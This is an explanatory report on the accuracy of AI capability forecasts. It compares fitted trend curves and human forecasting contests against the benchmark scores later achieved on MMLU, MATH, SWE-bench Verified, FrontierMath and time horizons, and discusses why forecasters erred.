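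This is consistent with Owen's result. Developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute, so compute alone is a poor predictor of performance on a narrow task where scores rise steeply. A model's results on other tests reflect those differences.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted performance on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions. They held out the top 10% of models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10% lower. The test was small because very few models fall in the top 10%.

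As their strongest safeguard, they published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newly released models. The predictions held up well, even for Llama 3.1-405B, a much larger model than any used for the fit. But they collected the last of these models on 1 September 2024, shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the check did not cover the change in training methods that followed.

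A more basic limitation is that the method can predict a model's score on one test only after someone has run that model on several others. A researcher can use it to skip an expensive evaluation, but not to predict what the best model will score next year.

### Forecasting from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues tried to fill this gap by predicting frontier scores from dates. They compared six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, using six benchmarks that included MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Each method starts from a model's release date or training compute. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict a general measure of ability and convert it into a score. That measure is either the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses.

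The researchers sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Only models at the frontier counted towards the error. The table gives the average RMSE in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
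|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the benchmark score. This general measure probably helps because it combines many tests and so is less noisy than any single score. The ranking of methods is uncertain, though, because each group contained only a few frontier models.

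An error of 8 points is also large for forecasts this short. Some test periods lasted only two months, and a benchmark that rises 30 points a year gains 5 points in that time. For the shortest periods, the typical error could therefore have been larger than the change being predicted.

The researchers then forecast future scores on three agent benchmarks. They used the Elo method because ratings were available for nearly all leading models. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, they predicted that by January 2026 the best systems might reach 87%, and models in a simple setup without much tuning might reach 54%. The setup greatly affects scores on this benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the researchers' simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

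The forecast of 87% was too high by around 10 points. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best score in mid-2025 as 74.5% and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. Kaliaperumal reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in November 2025, and Fourati reproduces a score of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error would be slightly smaller if a better setup would have raised these scores. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method left out the gains from longer reasoning.

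Their forecast of when scores would reach 90% was more accurate. The central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Four models released in July 2026 scored above 93%, so systems passed 90% within the interval and at most about four months after the central estimate. A curve can therefore predict the date of a given score fairly well even if it predicts the score on a given date poorly, especially when scores are rising quickly.

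The other two forecasts for January 2026 were 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering on which human experts score 1. The available evidence on their accuracy is indirect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median human forecast for the end of 2025 was about right on RE-Bench but 20 points too low on Cybench, so accuracy on one or two benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy on another.

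### A cutoff just before reasoning models

Ho and colleagues backtested a trend on their linked capability scale, which has no maximum score. They fitted a straight line to record-setting models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated later scores. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

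The researchers chose this cutoff because reasoning models were about to appear, and they describe it as in some sense the most pessimistic choice. Even so, the error was modest, which is encouraging for straight-line forecasts. But this is only one cutoff, and a different unexpected change might have caused a larger error.

The size of the error also depends on which models the line is fitted to. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. A line through these two models would have predicted about 2.0 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. That error of about 0.65 units is more than a year of progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units per year.

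### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares forecasting curves more systematically. It covers four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from individual questions on several competition-level and research-level tests
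- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The candidate curves range from steady progress to growth that becomes infinite.

| Curve | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One constant rate for the whole period |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and all others |
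| Piecewise linear | One constant rate, or two with a break that the software finds |
| Log-augmented linear | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Gains grow as a power of time greater than 1 |
| Exponential | The rate grows by a constant factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | The measure becomes infinite on a particular date |

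Epoch AI used an expanding window, adding one observation at a time. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. After each cutoff, it calculated the RMSE for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month RMSE as the main criterion in advance so that it could not later pick the period with the most interesting result.

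Uneven release timing can also distort the comparison, because a month with many releases counts heavily in an average over models. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with data prepared in four ways, including versions that gave every day equal weight. It also checked whether removing a single observation, or a block of 10% of the data, changed which curve ranked first. The main conclusions stayed the same.

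The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test is much stronger evidence for acceleration than for any particular growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Acceleration may also have been missed because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

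Forecasters could not have used the winning curve in the same way at the time. In June 2024, the first cutoff for the ECI, there were no public reasoning models to fit a second line to. Even in late 2024, a forecaster would have had to decide from a handful of releases that reasoning models needed a separate trend. Epoch AI added the split to its list of candidates in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning training had mattered. The backtest shows that the split describes the change well and that the faster line was useful once it had enough points, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

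The result may also not carry over to knowledge benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures centre on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Recalling an obscure fact depends more on what a model has stored. A forecaster who applied the two- to threefold acceleration to SimpleQA would need separate evidence that progress on short factual questions had sped up too.

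### How far ahead have the tests looked?

Epoch AI's six-month error includes every observation within six months of a cutoff, so if releases are spread evenly, the average forecast looks only about three months ahead. Likewise, the 12-month error mostly reflects forecasts of around six months. Pimpale and colleagues' real forecasts covered 11 months, and the test by Ho and colleagues covered a year. Finnveden predicted each model's scores from an estimate of its compute instead of a date, so those tests have no specific forecast length in months.

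The longer tests also overlap a great deal. The 22 months between the first ECI cutoff in June 2024 and Epoch AI's report in April 2026 are too short for two separate 12-month tests. The arrival of reasoning models affects most of the comparisons. Moving the cutoff forward by one model adds another forecast but very little independent evidence.

Short tests can't show how forecast errors grow over several years, because the growth depends on what causes the errors. Suppose a six-month forecast of the ECI misses by 2 points. If the trend is correct and individual models vary around it, a three-year forecast should also miss by about 2 points. If the slope is wrong, the error after three years would be 12 points, nearly a year of progress at the recent rate.

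The choice of curve matters even more over long periods. Suppose a straight line and a quadratic for the ECI start at the same level with the same slope, and the quadratic is 1 point higher after six months. Individual ECI scores are too uncertain for such a small gap to show reliably. But the gap grows with the square of time, so it would reach 36 points after three years, almost as much as the 42 points the straight line would rise at 14 points a year.

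None of these backtests has measured the error of date-based forecasts three or five years ahead. For the ECI, a five-year forecast from the first cutoff can't be checked until June 2029.

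## How accurately have people forecast benchmark scores?

People also forecast benchmark scores by judgement, combining past trends with what they know about coming models. Contests and surveys have recorded many such forecasts since 2021, a few of them made three or four years ahead. Most early forecasts were far too low. Some later ones came much closer, but accuracy varies greatly by forecaster and benchmark.

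### Scoring a forecast that has a range

Most contests ask for a probability distribution, not a single number. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), by a machine-learning professor, gives one for the best MMLU score by June 2023. Steinhardt saw a 25% chance that the score would be below 77%, a 50% chance that it would be below 82%, and a 75% chance that it would be below 89%. The best score turned out to be GPT-4's 86.4%. Interpolating between the last two figures gives the percentile at which the outcome fell:

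50 + 25 × (86.4 − 82) / (89 − 82) ≈ 66

Steinhardt had therefore given a 66% chance to a lower score than the actual one.

A single percentile is weak evidence of skill. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If most are above 50, the forecaster tends to predict scores that are too low. If many are close to 0 or 100, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it should contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

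A forecaster can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful. The log score also rewards precision:

log score = log [*f*(*x*) / *u*(*x*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome *x*, and *u*(*x*) is the density under a forecast that treats every possible outcome as equally likely. A positive score means the forecaster did better than that uninformed forecast.

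### The 2021 contest on MMLU and MATH

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters win money for accuracy. Participants predicted the best scores AI systems would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years on MMLU and on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems.

| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
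|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |

Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH.

The MATH result depended on a coincidence of timing, though. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, and the previous record was only about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The MMLU miss depended less on timing, because DeepMind's Gopher had already scored 60.0% in December 2021, above the median forecast for the following June.

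The contest also tested a four-year forecast, which is rare. In 2021 the crowd expected the best MATH score to reach 52% by June 2025, a forecast Steinhardt then found surprisingly optimistic. By June 2025, leading models scored over 97% on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems, so the forecast was about 45 points too low.

### Better forecasts for June 2023

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group made them in a one-hour exercise, and their written reasoning shows how they combined several approaches.

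The best MMLU score had risen by about 1.2 points a month, and the group assumed that it would keep rising at 75% of that pace, or 10.8 points in a year. They then compared Chinchilla, the record-holder, with Minerva, which scored about 20 points higher on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects (19 of the 57). A model that matched the better of the two on every subject would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla and score 74.2%. Adding the 10.8 points from the trend gave 85%, while adding smaller likely improvements instead gave about 79%. Steinhardt chose a median between these figures and allowed for an 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear.

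| Forecast for June 2023 | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, median in July 2022 | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Steinhardt, median | 82% | 73% |
| Metaculus, median | similar to Steinhardt's | 74% |
| *Actual score* | *86.4%* | *69.6%* |

On MATH, the actual score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. Extending the earlier trend would have given a score of 85%, but Steinhardt expected progress to slow to about 60% of its earlier pace, and it slowed to about 55%.

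Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts, did about as well as Steinhardt. The two are not independent, because Steinhardt saw the Metaculus forecasts and moved the MATH forecast towards them. Steinhardt later judged that Hypermind had done better on MATH, because its range was narrower and still contained the result, but notably worse on MMLU, where the result fell far outside its range. In July 2022, Steinhardt had noted that Hypermind's MMLU median was below 74.2%, which developers could plausibly reach just by combining the strengths of two existing models.

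In July 2022, Metaculus users also forecast further ahead, expecting the best MMLU score to be 88% in June 2024 and 93% in June 2025. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in May 2024 and o1 scored 91.8% that December, so both forecasts were probably within a few points. The three-year forecast is impressive given that the record was 67.5% at the time, although faulty questions limited how high scores could go, so even a very optimistic forecaster couldn't have overshot by much. On MATH, the median forecast for 2025 was 88%, about 10 points too low if MATH-500 scores are a fair guide.

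### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests) made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probabilities that each group gave to the outcomes that later occurred.

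| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but both groups expected too little progress. An event with a 25% probability is not very surprising by itself, so the evidence of bias is that all four errors were underestimates of progress. This evidence is weaker than four unrelated errors would be, because general progress in language models affected all four outcomes.

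The participants were too optimistic about some other new technologies. They expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did, and they underestimated the cost of green hydrogen. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Individual participants in the tournament were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it was better than extending the trend. These comparisons cover every topic in the tournament, including many unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly, so they don't show that extending the trend would have been more accurate on the AI benchmarks alone.

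### Benchmarks compared with other signs of progress

A separate Metaculus tournament covered AI more broadly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The questions fell into four groups: benchmark scores, computing power, economic indicators and numbers of research papers.

Prieto calculated where each outcome fell, as a percentile of its forecast, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that error was small enough to be due to chance. The forecasts seemed unbiased when all questions were combined, with percentiles consistent with an even spread, even though the benchmark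 errors ran in the opposite direction to the others.

The forecasts were only slightly useful overall. About 70% had a positive log score, and the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between forecasts made less than a year ahead and those made about two years ahead. Accuracy also did not improve with the number of forecasters, although every question had at least 25.

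The finding that benchmarks outpaced everything else is less general than it sounds, because some of the other indicators were poor measures of AI progress. The computing questions covered the world's top 500 supercomputers, among other things, and those machines mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over a few months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

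### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on HLE by the end of the year. They gave no probability, so the forecast can't be given a percentile or log score. The top score without tools in Stanford HAI's 2026 report is 38.3%, about 12 points below that threshold. Systems that could search the web and run code came closer.

In a fuller test, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people for their forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

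| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
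| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

The respondents did much better than the forecasters of 2021. Two of their median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. On average, about 81% of their intervals contained the actual score, close to the ideal 80%. But this average covers only five benchmarks, and fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

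The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck. Many respondents answered before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and their median was about 30% too low. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. The two errors largely cancelled in the combined median.

The respondents' forecasts also compare well with Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves. Both overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by similar amounts. The curve was slightly closer on Cybench but far too low on RE-Bench, where the median respondent was almost exactly right.

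None of the five benchmarks is a pure knowledge test. FrontierMath comes closest in format, with fixed questions and checkable answers, but it tests difficult reasoning much more than recall. The respondents were also self-selected, so their accuracy does not show how well a typical expert would have done. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, 73% said they had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

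### Expert forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a more deliberately chosen group that includes scientists, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

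GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2026 answer will therefore be at least 33%, so the median expert's forecast was at least 19 points too low.

A reader pointed out that this score came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. Those four had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had combined. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a 95% interval from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, so a lucky score on one set can raise the result. The experts clearly missed the official answer, but their miss is weaker evidence that they misjudged the models' ability.

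Forecasters seem to have been cautious about time horizons too. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left until the end of December. The experts' median implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by then, or a doubling about every 216 days. This is close to METR's original estimate of 207 days but much slower than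 the 129 days measured since 2023. The experts' median therefore looks like a forecast from the older trend, though the comparison is only approximate because both METR rates are for tasks completed with 50% success.

### Why did people miss?

Some of the errors came from ignoring the trend in past scores. A few dozen people in the AI Digest survey explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI concluded that many had based them on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. But extending the trend would not have helped with MATH in 2021. The benchmark's makers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and thought substantial progress would need new methods. Those methods arrived within 18 months, including training on much more technical text and having the model write out its reasoning.

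People also tend to judge a test by how hard it is for humans, which is a poor guide to how soon models will improve on it. Most college-educated adults would solve well under half of the MATH problems, and the average person would struggle with MMLU, but a model trained on a huge amount of text may do better on a specialist exam than on a task that people do without effort. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters expected models to have trouble reading a screen, but models could do many of the tasks through text commands.

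Some forecasters started from outdated scores. In the early stage of the 2022 persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because most didn't know that Minerva had already scored 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts. But an outdated starting score doesn't always make the final forecast too low. Some AI Digest respondents started from 55% for SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%, yet the median forecast was still too high.

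Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution participants could enter. This may explain why some outcomes fell so far outside their ranges, but not why the medians were so low. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, to predict the 2026 MATH score with software that had no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Low pay can't explain that miss either, since Samotsvety received about $2,500, compared with around $20 per participant for each question on Hypermind.

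Two other errors came from reasonable guesses about how developers would behave. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might draw attention to their models' ability to attack computer systems. Others expected companies to work so hard on SWE-bench Verified that scores would approach 90%.

A recent jump in scores can also lead people to forecast too high. The Epoch AI analyst had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and attributes the error partly to giving too much weight to o3's sudden gain. A few respondents also forgot that scores have a maximum. On RE-Bench, they forecast more than 1.82, the average of the estimated limits for the seven tasks.

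### Has the bias shrunk?

Forecast errors were much larger in 2021 than in 2025, which suggests that forecasters learned to expect faster progress, although different people answered different questions each time. The AI Digest survey attracted people who already expected rapid progress, while the Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel still underestimated scores on a coding benchmark the same winter.

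The difference may have more to do with the benchmarks' starting scores than with forecasters' general optimism about AI. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath were already well above zero when many respondents answered, whereas scores on MATH in 2021 and LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2025 were still near the bottom of the scale. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later.

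Earlier surveys also give little sign that forecasters steadily learn. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, asked experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only one later outcome fell outside their 90% intervals, which was AI's failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The experts expected AI to write high-school history essays by around 2023, which was about right. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, experts thought such essays were still years away. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write them, as Planned Obsolescence points out.

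### Forecasts of real-world effects

The AI Digest respondents were less accurate when forecasting AI's effects outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

Respondents received an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, and many respondents had expected it only to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure.

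By contrast, they overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did.

These errors don't all go in the same direction, so forecasters can't correct for them by raising or lowering all their forecasts. Epoch AI suspects that people did worse at forecasting real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.
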